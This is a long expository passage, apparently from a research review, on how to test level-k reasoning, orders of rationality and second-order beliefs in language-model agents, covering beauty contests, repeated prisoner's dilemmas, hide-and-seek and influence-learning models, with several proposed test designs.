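Published tests on language models have mostly used level-k reasoning. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek R1. They first told each model how many levels its opponent reasons and checked whether it chose the best response. Most models could do this at fairly deep levels. In the beauty contest, many errors were arithmetic slips, and widening the accepted margin from 5 to 10 per cent of the correct number often improved scores considerably. This part of the study tests whether a model can act on a belief it is given, not whether it would form that belief itself.

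When free to choose, the models usually stopped at level 3 or 4, well below the levels they had just shown they could reach. Their reasoning traces often reached higher levels before returning to lower ones. In 37 per cent of runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking took more steps than its final answer needed. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli then told the models who their opponent was. The table gives the most common level for five of the models in the beauty contest. "Equilibrium" means a guess of 0, which further reasoning would not change.

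| Model | Against a human | Against a language model | Against an expert | Against "yourself" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | 4 | equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | equilibrium | 5 | equilibrium |

Each level is the best response to the level below it, so the choices of all five models imply that they expected deeper reasoning from other language models than from people. All eight models played the equilibrium when the opponent was "yourself". In some traces, models argue that a language model has learned from human text and will therefore reason about one level beyond a human. Because models expect different things from the same kind of opponent, it is doubtful that two of them start from a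 common prior.

The low levels against humans were sensible. Teo puts the average human guess in the best-known early experiment at 36.7, and two thirds of that is about 24. Level 2 comes close with a guess of 22.2, while the equilibrium guess of 0 would lose. A deeper level is therefore better only if the opponents also reason deeply. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) found that reasoning models such as o1 played at least one to two levels deeper than standard models such as GPT-4. This gap may reflect a difference in ability, in what the models expect of other players, or in both.

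Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that many games can't separate levels of reasoning. Suppose two players divide a pile of items, and each gets its claim only if the claims are compatible. If level 0 claims some of the items, level 1 claims the rest. Level 2 then claims what level 1 leaves, which is the same set that level 0 claimed. A game identifies levels up to some depth only if every level up to that depth chooses a different action.

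In one game they built to meet this condition, five players in a ring each name a number from 1 to 20 and receive that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and 3 extra for exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. A level-0 player ignores the neighbours and names 20. Level 1 names 17, which earns 27, and the next levels name 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Because the sequence jumps upward twice, subtracting 3 each time fails from level 4 on. The game has little in common with Kneeland's, because each player depends on both neighbours, nobody has a dominant action, and the answer depends on what level 0 does.

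Zhang and Sarkar tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro on this ring and three two-player games, against opponents from level 0 to level 9. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek chose the exact best response in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41 to 54 per cent, mostly because it stopped one level short against the deeper opponents, although each best response in its chain of reasoning was usually correct.

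An agent in a repeated dilemma sees a history of play but isn't told its partner's depth of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar's other condition is closer to this, because the models saw 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to infer its level. With the least noisy histories, the models' accuracy was still 81 to 91 per cent in the simplest game, but it was 55 to 66 per cent in the ring game, 10 to 18 per cent in an auction and at most 2.5 per cent in a bargaining game. Against the deepest opponents, the models usually identified the opponent correctly in their traces, but in 64 of 80 trials they then chose the level-0 action. The models were more often right when they mentioned in a trace what the opponent expected of them. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, accuracy was 21 per cent with such a remark and 10 per cent without. This may mean that second-order reasoning helps, or that models write such remarks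 more often in trials they find easy.

### Orders of rationality in a three-round dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma of known length can also test orders of rationality. Suppose two players who care only about their own points play three rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A rational player chooses its best move at every history, given what it believes there. Certainty that the partner is rational must be strong belief, meaning that the player keeps it after any move a rational partner could have made.

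In round three, defection earns more whatever the partner does, so first-order rationality is enough to guarantee it. In round two, defecting could lower a player's total payoff only if its partner would punish it in round three. A second-order rational player is certain that its partner will defect in round three anyway, so it defects in round two as well. A player is guaranteed to defect in round one only if it is certain that its partner will defect in both later rounds regardless of what it does first. A second-order rational partner would do that, which means the player has to be third-order rational.

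| Order of rationality | Rounds in which it must defect | A belief that makes earlier cooperation worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | The partner plays tit-for-tat |
| Second | 2 and 3 | The partner plays tit-for-tat but defects in round 3 |
| Third | 1, 2 and 3 | None |

Against tit-for-tat, a player that cooperates twice and then defects earns 11 points, compared with 7 for defecting throughout. If the partner will defect in round three regardless, the best plan is to cooperate once and then defect, which earns 9. A second-order rational player can expect its partner to defect in round three, because a rational partner that expected tit-for-tat would do so.

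Guaranteeing defection one round earlier requires one more order of rationality, so in a ten-round game only tenth-order rationality guarantees defection from the start. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated some of the time in every round but the last, so most of its play met only the requirement of first-order rationality.

Cooperation in round one rules out third-order rationality if the player cares only about its points, but defection in all three rounds does little to establish it. A player that gives no thought to its partner's reasoning would also defect every time if it expected the partner always to defect or always to cooperate.

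### A taste for cooperation and a slight doubt

Even inferring a low order of rationality from cooperation fails if the agent wants something besides its own points. Suppose it values each of its partner's points at a weight w. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is better when w is above two thirds. If the partner defects, a weight above one quarter is enough. An agent with a weight of 0.7 will therefore cooperate in the last round whatever it expects its partner to do, and the test will misclassify its generosity as irrationality.

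Teo's results on Qwen 2.5 illustrate the problem. Teo had groups of four agents play a ten-round public goods game, using versions of the model from 0.5B to 32B. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and every token put into the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. People's contributions in the same game fell by 0.91 tokens per round, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. Even when the prompt announced the last round, the 32B model almost always contributed its usual amount. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the kind of game but not to the approaching end.

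Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each category of game. But a token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so a selfish player at level 1 or above contributes nothing in a single round, whatever it expects. Steady contributions don't correspond to any such level, and a preference for cooperation would explain them just as well. Instruction-tuned versions also opened with larger contributions than the untuned versions, which Teo attributes to a cooperative tendency from that training. Teo notes that some larger models do defect in the last round, so the result should not be extended to larger models.

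Purely selfish players can have a reason to cooperate early as well. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a slight doubt about the partner is enough. A simple calculation gives the idea. Suppose an agent thinks its partner plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. It compares defecting throughout with a cautious plan, which is to cooperate until the partner defects or the last round arrives. In a game of T rounds, the expected points are

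cautious plan: q(3T + 2) + (1 − q)(T − 1)

always defect: q(T + 4) + (1 − q)T.

The cautious plan is better when q is greater than 1/(2T − 1), which is 20 per cent in a three-round game, and about 5 per cent in a ten-round game and 1 per cent in a fifty-round game. The agent risks one point to find out whether the partner reciprocates, and gains about two points a round if it does.

In the model of Kreps and colleagues, the selfish partner also knows about the doubt. It therefore has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, since revealing that it is selfish would end the cooperation. Smaller doubts can then sustain cooperation, and the number of rounds in which either player defects has a limit that does not grow with the length of the game. An agent that cooperates for eight of ten rounds may have reasoned deeply but be unsure of its partner. A language model told only about "the other player"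 has good reason to be unsure, and it might suspect tit-for-tat because the strategy is well known.

### A ring of repeated dilemmas

Kneeland's idea can be combined with the repeated dilemma to reduce the influence of a taste for cooperation. The following design is a proposal. Three players, A, B and C, each choose a plan for a three-round prisoner's dilemma from a list of four:

- tit-for-tat;
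- tit-for-tat, but defect in round three;
- cooperate in round one, then defect;
- always defect.

A program scores A by playing A's plan against B's, B by playing B's plan against C's, and C by playing C's plan against A's. C also receives a 20-point bonus for choosing one particular plan, which is tit-for-tat in one version and always defect in the other. The bonus is larger than any difference the game itself could make to C's score, so that plan is dominant for C.

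| Position | Order needed | Choice if C's bonus is for tit-for-tat | Choice if C's bonus is for always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | First | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
| B | Second | Tit-for-tat, but defect in round three | Always defect |
| A | Third | Cooperate in round one, then defect | Always defect |

The agent under test takes each position in both versions, and the tester checks in which positions its choice changes as predicted. In position A, it cannot reward B, because A's plan affects only C's points. It may still want to be kind to C, but it can do so equally in both versions, so kindness alone would not make it switch. The tester can weaken this motive further by filling the other positions with programs and telling the agent that nobody receives their points.

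An agent that makes the same choice in both versions remains hard to interpret, since strong kindness could keep its reasoning from affecting its choice. Doubt about B also matters less than it would in a long game. When C's bonus is for always defect, A has a reason to abandon always defect for a cautious plan only if it thinks B is more than 20 per cent likely to play tit-for-tat. As in the original ring games, a change of choice between versions is evidence of higher-order reasoning only if the exclusion restriction holds, and the tester would have to repeat each version to measure random variation.

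### Levels of reasoning about whole strategies

Applying level-k reasoning to a repeated prisoner's dilemma one round at a time reveals little, because players at every level from 1 upwards defect. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha apply it to strategies for the whole game. Their 394 participants played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each round. At the start of each game, they chose one of ten strategies, including always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. A level-0 player chooses among the ten at random. A level-1 player expects the opponent to do this and best responds, and a level-2 player best responds to a level-1 player.

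In one treatment, a player earned 32 points for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection, and 50 for defecting against a cooperator. With these payoffs, always defecting is the best response to random strategies, so a level-1 player chooses it. It is also the best response to a partner that always defects, so a level-2 player chooses it too. The two levels therefore could not be told apart from their choices in this treatment, however many were observed.

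Gill and Rosokha could separate the two levels because they also asked participants for the probability that others would choose each strategy, before the first and last games were played out. One participant who chose always defect was certain that others would do the same, which fits level 2. Another made the same choice but expected half of the others to always defect and half to punish each defection twice, which fits neither level. In the first game, allowing for some error, 15 per cent of participants had choices and beliefs that fitted only level 1, 20 per cent only level 2, and 35 per cent both. By the last game, the share fitting only level 2 had risen to 33 per cent.

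The results also depend on the list of strategies, because a level-0 player chooses from it at random. If an experimenter added several forgiving strategies, a level-1 player would expect more forgiveness and might respond differently. A tester who gives a language-model agent the same ten strategies should therefore vary the list and ask for the agent's beliefs about the strategies.

### Games the model has read about

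The beauty contest, the prisoner's dilemma and backward induction all appear in textbooks, so a model may repeat a known answer without reasoning about the other players. Zhang and Sarkar cite two studies from 2026 that suggest this happens. Nie and colleagues found that performance fell sharply when randomly generated payoff tables replaced named games. Georgousis and colleagues found that models kept playing the familiar strategy after a change in payoffs moved the equilibrium.

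Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tried to rule out recall by using a payoff table with no name or story and six actions for each player. Most models could still follow a supplied belief about the opponent to a fairly deep level, so memory of famous games can't explain all of their success. Zhang and Sarkar changed the payoffs of a well-known number game so that the published solution was no longer correct.

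One can do the same with the three-round dilemma. Suppose that in round three only, mutual cooperation pays 6 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector pays 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then dominant in round three, so both players will cooperate there whatever happened earlier. Neither can punish an earlier defection, so third-order rational players defect in rounds one and two and cooperate in round three. A model that recites the textbook answer would defect in all three rounds, and one with a strong preference for cooperation would cooperate in all three.

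This test is also a proposal. The tester should give the actions neutral labels and vary the numbers. If a model defects twice and then cooperates, it has probably used the payoffs it was given. But it may not have reasoned about its partner's beliefs, because an agent that expects its partner to cooperate in every round would choose the same three moves.

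## Tracking what the other player expects

In a repeated dilemma, an agent's move can change its partner's next move by changing what the partner expects. For example, a partner might cooperate only while it expects cooperation in return. If the agent defects once, the partner will think the agent is less likely to cooperate and may defect in the next round. To predict this partner well, the agent has to track both how often the partner has cooperated and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate.

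### Two learning rules

Fictitious play is a learning rule that treats the partner's cooperation as a fixed rate and estimates it from the partner's past moves. Let pₜ be the agent's forecast that the partner will cooperate in round t, and let Pₜ be 1 if the partner then cooperates and 0 if it defects. The new forecast is

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η(Pₜ − pₜ),

where η is the weight of the latest move. In the original version, described in *Foresight in a Game of Leadership*, this weight is 1/(1 + t), which makes the forecast a running average. A constant η gives recent moves more weight.

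Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008), in *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans*, developed a rule called influence learning, which adds a second correction. Let qₜ be the agent's estimate of how likely its partner thought it was to cooperate, and let Qₜ be 1 if the agent did cooperate and 0 if it defected. Then

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η(Pₜ − pₜ) + κ(Qₜ − qₜ).

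The difference Qₜ − qₜ measures how much the agent's move surprised its partner, and κ sets how strongly that surprise affects the partner's next move. If κ is 0, the rule reduces to fictitious play. Hampton and colleagues studied a competitive game, but *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas* applies the same form of update to people's cooperation.

Suppose an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.7 and thinks the partner puts its own cooperation at 0.8. The agent defects and the partner cooperates. With η = 0.2 and κ = 0.3, the two rules give

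fictitious play: 0.7 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.76

influence learning: 0.76 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.52.

After defecting against a partner who cooperated, the fictitious player raises its forecast of the partner's cooperation because it has seen one more cooperative move. The influence learner expects its defection to make the partner less likely to cooperate. If it had cooperated instead, its forecast would have risen to 0.82.

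The agent cannot observe q, so in the usual version of influence learning it infers q from p by calculating which estimate of the agent's cooperation would lead the partner to cooperate with probability p. The second-order belief is then a function of the first-order one, so the two cannot conflict. A researcher who fits this rule to an agent's moves therefore assumes hierarchical coherence, as does one who uses types.

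An agent can also foresee retaliation without any second-order belief. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* models people as fictitious players that count their opponents' whole strategies instead of single moves. An agent that believes its partner plays tit-for-tat can predict that the partner will answer a defection with a defection, even though tit-for-tat only copies the other player's last move and involves no expectations. Evidence that an agent anticipates its partner's reaction therefore doesn't show that it tracks the partner's expectations.

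### Asking people for both orders of belief

An experimenter can ask human players directly for their second-order beliefs. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, did so in a three-stage game. Player A moves at the first and third stages, and player B moves at the second. At each stage the mover can stay or leave, and leaving ends the game.

| How the game ends | A's points | B's points |
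|---|---|---|
| A leaves at stage 1 | 20 | 10 |
| B leaves at stage 2 | 10 | 40 |
| A leaves at stage 3 | 40 | 30 |
| Nobody leaves | 25 | 45 |

By backward induction, A leaves at stage 1, because A would leave at stage 3 and B would therefore do better to leave at stage 2. Yet both would earn more if they reached stage 3. A does best to stay at stage 1 if A thinks B is more than one third likely to stay at stage 2. B should stay only if B thinks A is more than two thirds likely to stay at stage 3.

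In a second treatment, the two players' points always added up to 50, so staying could not increase the total. Wang chose payoffs that kept the thresholds at one third and two thirds. Each treatment had 60 students, who played 15 rounds with changing partners and chose their moves for all stages in advance.

A then stated whether B had more likely chosen to stay or to leave. B divided 100 per cent among six cells, one for each combination of A's three plans and two possible statements. This gave the joint distribution over the other player's moves and forecasts that a test of hierarchical coherence requires. Because the program had recorded A's statement, Wang could pay B by a quadratic score. If A had stayed at stage 1, B learned this and filled in the four remaining cells again.

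Players chose a best response to their stated beliefs more often when the total was constant (p = 0.02 for A and 0.09 for B), though not always in either treatment. B players were also more often certain that A was rational when the total was constant, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.14). Once A had stayed, B was rarely certain that A was both rational and expecting B to stay. Wang attributes the treatment differences to players reasoning about payoffs other than points, since some like a larger total and others suspect that their partners do.

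Some of the apparent irrationality may come from the form of the question A is asked. Suppose A thinks B will stay with probability 0.4. Staying then earns A 22 points on average instead of 20, but A's honest answer is that B will probably leave. Wang classifies staying while predicting that B will leave as irrational, although A has made no mistake. Wang uses the same classification to judge whether B believes that A is rational, so it affects the second-order results too.

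Wang's data cannot show whether the two orders of belief agreed, because B never gave a separate forecast of A's plan. With a language-model agent, a tester could get that forecast from a second copy of the agent.

### Fitting belief models to 2,099 agents

Another approach is to fit learning rules to the players' moves instead of asking them about their beliefs. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people in two competitive games.

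The first was the inspection game, which Hampton and colleagues had also used. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns money by working when inspected or shirking when not. For 150 rounds, people and language models played the employee against a program that used influence learning. The models were gemini-2.0-flash, deepseek-chat, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 and gpt-5-2025-08-07, and their prompts showed the last ten rounds. All but GPT-5 also played a version in which they had to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, a technique taken from Akata and colleagues.

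Sohail and colleagues compared four descriptions of how each group played: influence learning, fictitious play, reinforcement learning (repeating actions that have been rewarded) and a fixed rate of working with no learning.

| Group | Average payoff (maximum 1) | Rate of switching moves | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | 0.455 | Influence learning |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | 0.531 | Influence learning |
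| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 0.044 | Reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.556 | 0.696 | Influence learning |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 0.004 | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.502 | 0.393 | Fictitious play |
| Gemini, predicting first | 0.448 | 0.223 | Influence learning |

When GPT-5 was not asked for predictions, it earned about as much as people did. An employee who tossed a coin every round would average 0.5, so even the best groups did only slightly better than chance. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek earned less than 0.5 because they shirked nearly every round, a pattern the employer could learn to exploit.

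The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters in place of the moves' usual names, against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 earned more than people did against all three programs. Its average score rose by 0.057 points a round with each additional level of reasoning in the program, while people's fell by 0.032. DeepSeek's score fell much more steeply than people's.

To find out whether players had adapted to the program's level, Sohail and colleagues fitted a model from an earlier human study, *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*. The model uses a player's moves to estimate how likely the player thinks it is that the opponent is at each level. GPT-5's moves mostly matched reasoning one level above the opponent, whichever program it faced. People's moves clearly did so only against the level-0 program. By the last round, the estimated belief in the correct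 level was also higher for GPT-5 than for people.

The calculated beliefs come from the moves and the fitted model's assumptions, and GPT-5 was not asked what it thought of its opponent. When the comparison penalised complexity, a different model with a simpler rule for updating confidence in each level described GPT-5 best. The analysis of adaptation left out the 45 per cent of rounds in which no level had a calculated probability above 0.5. Within each group, players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher.

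### Opponents whose beliefs are known

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) could compare a model's reports of its opponent's beliefs with the true values. Their game was repeated hide-and-seek, in which two players choose between two places at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse.

Three of the opponents were simple programs, such as one that repeats a winning choice and changes a losing one. The other three were recursive learners. The simplest, ToM0, estimates how often the other player chooses each place. ToM1 models its opponent as a ToM0 learner, and ToM2 also considers that its opponent may be modelling a learner. In each round, a tester can read two probabilities from a recursive learner: q, the probability that it will choose place 1, and b, its estimate of the probability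 that the model will choose place 1. (The q of influence learning corresponds to b here, not to this q.) If the model's second-order belief is accurate, it will match b.

The recursive programs come from work on human players. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), people beat the sophisticated versions when they thought they were playing one another, but lost when they thought they were gambling in a casino. Whether a player reasons about beliefs at all can therefore depend on what kind of opponent it thinks it faces. In ordinary play, Xie and colleagues did not tell the language models what kind of opponent they faced.

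The main test of beliefs used GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort and recorded histories of up to ten rounds. GPT-5.4 forecast either just the opponent's next choice or both that choice and the opponent's belief b. Across 24 matches, its reports of b had a mean squared error of 0.027, higher than the 0.013 it would have had by answering 0.5 every time. Asking for b did not reliably improve the forecast of the next choice, which had an error of 0.059 with the additional question and 0.064 without it.

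A constant guess of 0.5 is hard to beat here because the programs' beliefs stay fairly close to 0.5. Suppose the true belief alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and a model reports 0.2 and 0.8. Every report is on the correct side of 0.5, but the squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.01 for the constant. Xie and colleagues point out that reports can correlate with the true beliefs and still have a larger error than the constant. GPT-5.4's reports were therefore inaccurate, but they may still have contained information about the programs' beliefs.

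The histories contained more information about the next choice than GPT-5.4 used. A predictor trained on other matches had a forecast error of 0.019 with the same observations, though part of its advantage came from having learned what these particular programs were like. Several different internal states can also fit a short history when the program's type and settings are unknown, in which case reasoning could not recover b exactly.

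### Using a belief and inferring one

In a separate experiment with 54 decisions from six matches, Xie and colleagues put a value for b into GPT-5.4's prompt. When given its own earlier estimate, the model chose the best action 36 times (66.7 per cent). When given the true value, it did so 52 times (96.3 per cent), and the forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. True values also led to much better choices than values taken from other matches, so the improvement did not come just from having a number in the prompt.

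This tests whether the model can use a second-order belief, which can be much easier than inferring one. If a seeker thinks the hider will choose place 1, the seeker will probably choose place 1, so the hider should choose place 2. GPT-5.4 could reason this way without understanding how the seeker had formed its belief. It was also able to carry out the full calculation when the prompt included the program's exact update rules. In that condition, 52 of 54 predictions were within 0.001 of the correct probability, and the other two were missing because one run ended early. The model had difficulty when the prompt supplied neither the belief nor the update rules, so that it had to work out from the history what the opponent believed.

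Asking for deeper beliefs gave mixed results. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 report the next choice alone, then with b, then with a further nested belief, with and without its own earlier answers in the prompt. Some of these setups gave smaller forecast errors, but the experiment had only six histories, one for each combination of role and program. Even with the deepest reports and its earlier answers in the prompt, GPT-5.4's belief reports had more than twice the error of the constant.

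Experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, showed a similar gap. Xie and colleagues trained it to forecast q from histories accompanied by the program's type and settings. On new matches, the forecast error was 0.012 with this information and 0.052 without it. Further training with the information omitted from half the examples reduced the error without it to 0.034, while the same amount of training with the information always present reduced it only to 0.049. Omitting the information from half the examples improved forecasts for ToM1 and ToM2 but made them worse for ToM0.

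Qwen2.5-7B could learn to play better without forming more accurate beliefs about its opponent. After training on good choices, its average result against ToM2 improved from −13.5 to +2.3 points per 50-round match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A second version, trained to write out a prediction of the opponent's move before choosing, also played better in both roles, but its belief reports had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for a constant guess. Reinforcement learning made a third version's stated forecast, best action and final choice agree more than 99 per cent of the time, but its forecasts were worse than a constant 0.5, and it still lost points on average.

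Requiring a model to write a prediction before moving also had uneven effects in live play. Against ToM2, GPT-5.4 without reasoning gained 9.0 points per match as hider and 1.7 as seeker, though the seeker gain could be chance. Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against the program that repeats winning choices. The Qwen comparison is less reliable because its older runs used somewhat different prompts.

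### What a good fit and a bad report can hide

Fitting a model requires only a record of moves, so researchers can use this method on any agent, including one that would misreport its beliefs. But the model that fits best among the candidates may still describe the agent badly. Sohail and colleagues checked this by simulating new play from the fitted rules. For GPT-5, influence learning reproduced the rate of working and the average payoff, but it produced switches in only 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 53 per cent in GPT-5's actual play. This mismatch matters because the second-order term is closely tied to switching in people. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* treats alternation between moves as a marker of influence learning, but an agent could also alternate simply to be unpredictable.

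When Gemini predicted the employer's move before choosing its own, influence learning described its moves best, but its predictions were right less than half the time. A rule with a second-order term can therefore fit the moves of an agent whose first-order forecasts are worse than guessing.

The fitted parameters are also hard to interpret for language models. People with a larger κ switched more and earned more, which supports reading κ as a measure of second-order reasoning. Agents running the same model under the same prompt hardly differed from one another, so there was little variation for testing this in language models. In addition, the printed formula for the employer's estimate of the employee makes the employer indifferent about inspecting when the employee works 20 per cent of the time, while the text puts the equilibrium at 50 per cent. These figures should match if both refer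 to the same payoffs. If the error is in the analysis and not only in the printed formula, it would distort the estimates of κ.

Verbal reports have the opposite weakness, because a model may have a usable estimate that it reports badly, as the probes of Sobotka and colleagues suggested. GPT-5.4 is a closed model, so Xie and colleagues could not look for a hidden estimate of b in its activations. Any such estimate apparently had little effect, since the model's forecasts of the opponent's next choice were also poor. An estimate that influences neither forecasts nor choices would be a weak candidate for a belief on the predictive view described earlier.

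GPT-5's success is compatible with GPT-5.4's poor reports because the games, opponents and lengths of history differed, and because good play in hide-and-seek requires only a forecast on the correct side of 0.5. An open-weight model would allow a stronger test. A researcher could fit influence learning to the model's moves, calculate the second-order belief for each round, and check whether a probe's output or a separate copy's report tracks it. Agreement would be hard to explain if the fitted belief were only a convenient description.

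### From hide-and-seek to a dilemma

In hide-and-seek, one player's gain is the other's loss, so each wants to act against the other's expectations, and neither ever benefits from correcting the other's mistaken belief. In a dilemma, an agent may want its partner to expect cooperation and may gain by meeting that expectation. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner, not based on a language model, that tracks what a human teacher thinks it knows and speaks up when the teacher seems mistaken. The teachers then chose more informative examples. A model could be good at this kind of tracking and poor at hide-and-seek, or the reverse.

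Hide-and-seek and dilemmas also differ in which beliefs determine the best move. An agent in hide-and-seek only needs to forecast the opponent's next choice correctly. In a single round of a dilemma, defection earns more whatever the agent expects its partner to do, so the agent has to estimate how its move will change the partner's later behaviour. The rise from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent therefore gives little indication of how a supplied belief would affect an agent in a dilemma.

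A matching test needs a partner whose cooperation depends on what it expects. *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games* provides a precedent with people, who played a stag hunt (a game that rewards joint cooperation) with a program that varied its depth of reasoning. The following version for language-model agents is a proposal.

The partner is a program that keeps an estimate, b, of the agent's chance of cooperating. The estimate starts at 0.5. After each round, the program moves b 30 per cent of the way towards 1 if the agent cooperated, or towards 0 if the agent defected. The partner cooperates with probability b. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and there is a 90 per cent chance of another round.

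Cooperating once costs the agent 1 + b points on average in that round, so at most 2. It raises the partner's chance of cooperating by 0.3 in the next round compared with defecting, by 0.21 in the round after, and so on. Raising that chance from 0 to 1 in a later round would be worth 3 points to an agent that cooperates there and 4 to one that defects. Allowing for the chance that the game ends, the later gain is at least

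3 × (0.3 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 2.2 points.

A selfish agent that understands this partner should therefore cooperate in every round. If the chance of another round is only 50 per cent, cooperating gains at most 0.9 points later and loses at least 1 point immediately, so the same agent should always defect. It should also defect at either length against a control partner that replays moves recorded in an earlier game, because it cannot affect those moves.

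The tester would give separate copies of the agent the same history and ask for three numbers: the partner's current estimate b, the chance that the partner cooperates next round if the agent cooperates now, and the same chance if the agent defects now. The last two answers should differ by 0.3 with the responsive partner and be equal with the control partner. The histories would have to include both cooperation and defection by the agent, since otherwise they could not show how the partner responds. As in the experiment of Xie and colleagues, some prompts would supply the true b, others would supply a value from another history, and the rest would supply no value.

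An agent could pass much of this test by treating the partner as a slow version of tit-for-tat, without attributing any expectations to it. The tester can check for this by changing the partner's expectation before anyone has moved. The program starts with b at 0.8 in some games and 0.2 in others, and the prompt tells the agent that its partner has received a forecast that the agent will cooperate with that probability. The prompt also explains that the partner tends to cooperate when it expects cooperation. An agent that uses its partner's expectations should then forecast much more cooperation from the partner in the first round when b starts at 0.8. An agent that only considers how the partner reacts to past moves should make the same forecast in both cases, because there are no past moves.

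## Whether actions follow from beliefs in a repeated dilemma

A tester can check belief-action coherence by working out the best move given an agent's beliefs about its partner and seeing whether the agent makes it. The tester needs to know more than the agent's forecast of the partner's next move, because whether cooperation is the best move depends on what the partner would do later in response.

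### One forecast, two best responses

This example uses the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each round has a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. The table shows an agent's expected total payoff for two plans against three kinds of partner.

| Agent's plan | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
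| Grim trigger | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 | 20 |

For instance, an agent that always defects against grim trigger earns 8 points on average, because it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the three further rounds it can expect.

Suppose the agent thinks its partner plays grim trigger with probability m and otherwise always defects. Grim trigger does at least as well for the agent as always defecting if

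12m + 3(1 − m) ≥ 8m + 4(1 − m), or 4m ≥ 1 − m.

This holds when m is at least 0.2. An agent with m = 0.3 should therefore cooperate in the first round, even though it thinks its partner will probably defect.

If the agent instead thinks that the cooperative kind of partner cooperates unconditionally, its forecast for the first round is still m, but always defecting is now better at every value of m. If m is 0.7, an agent that believes the cooperative kind plays grim trigger gains 2.5 points by cooperating, while an agent that believes it cooperates unconditionally gains 5.9 by defecting. If an agent considers both kinds possible and its forecast is 0.7, defection becomes the better plan once unconditional cooperators account for more than about 0.21 of that 0.7.

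The same problem can arise in the middle of a game. Suppose that after a run of mutual cooperation, a program fault turns the agent's move into a defection. An agent sure that its partner plays tit-for-tat and an agent sure that its partner plays grim trigger both expect the partner to defect in the next round. Against tit-for-tat, the agent should cooperate, because accepting one punishment restores cooperation. Doing so earns 9 points on average, compared with 4 for defecting from then on. Against grim trigger, the agent should defect, because nothing restores cooperation.

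A tester therefore has to judge whether an agent's actions cohere with its beliefs by using its whole probability distribution over its partner's strategies. A tester who kept only the most likely strategy would wrongly call the agent with m = 0.3 incoherent for cooperating. When a model's reasoning mentions several things an opponent might do, Zhang and Sarkar score the model's choice by its expected payoff across all of them, with weights taken from the model's own phrases about likelihood.

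### Recovering beliefs about strategies from forecasts

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024) introduced a way to infer beliefs about strategies from forecasts. Its 302 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that lasted either exactly eight rounds or had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. Mutual cooperation paid each player 51 points and mutual defection 39, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. The first four games included no questions about beliefs. In every round after that, participants chose their own move and then, before seeing the other player's, stated how likely that player was to cooperate. A more accurate forecast raised their chance of winning a fixed prize, so reporting their true belief was the best choice even if they disliked risk.

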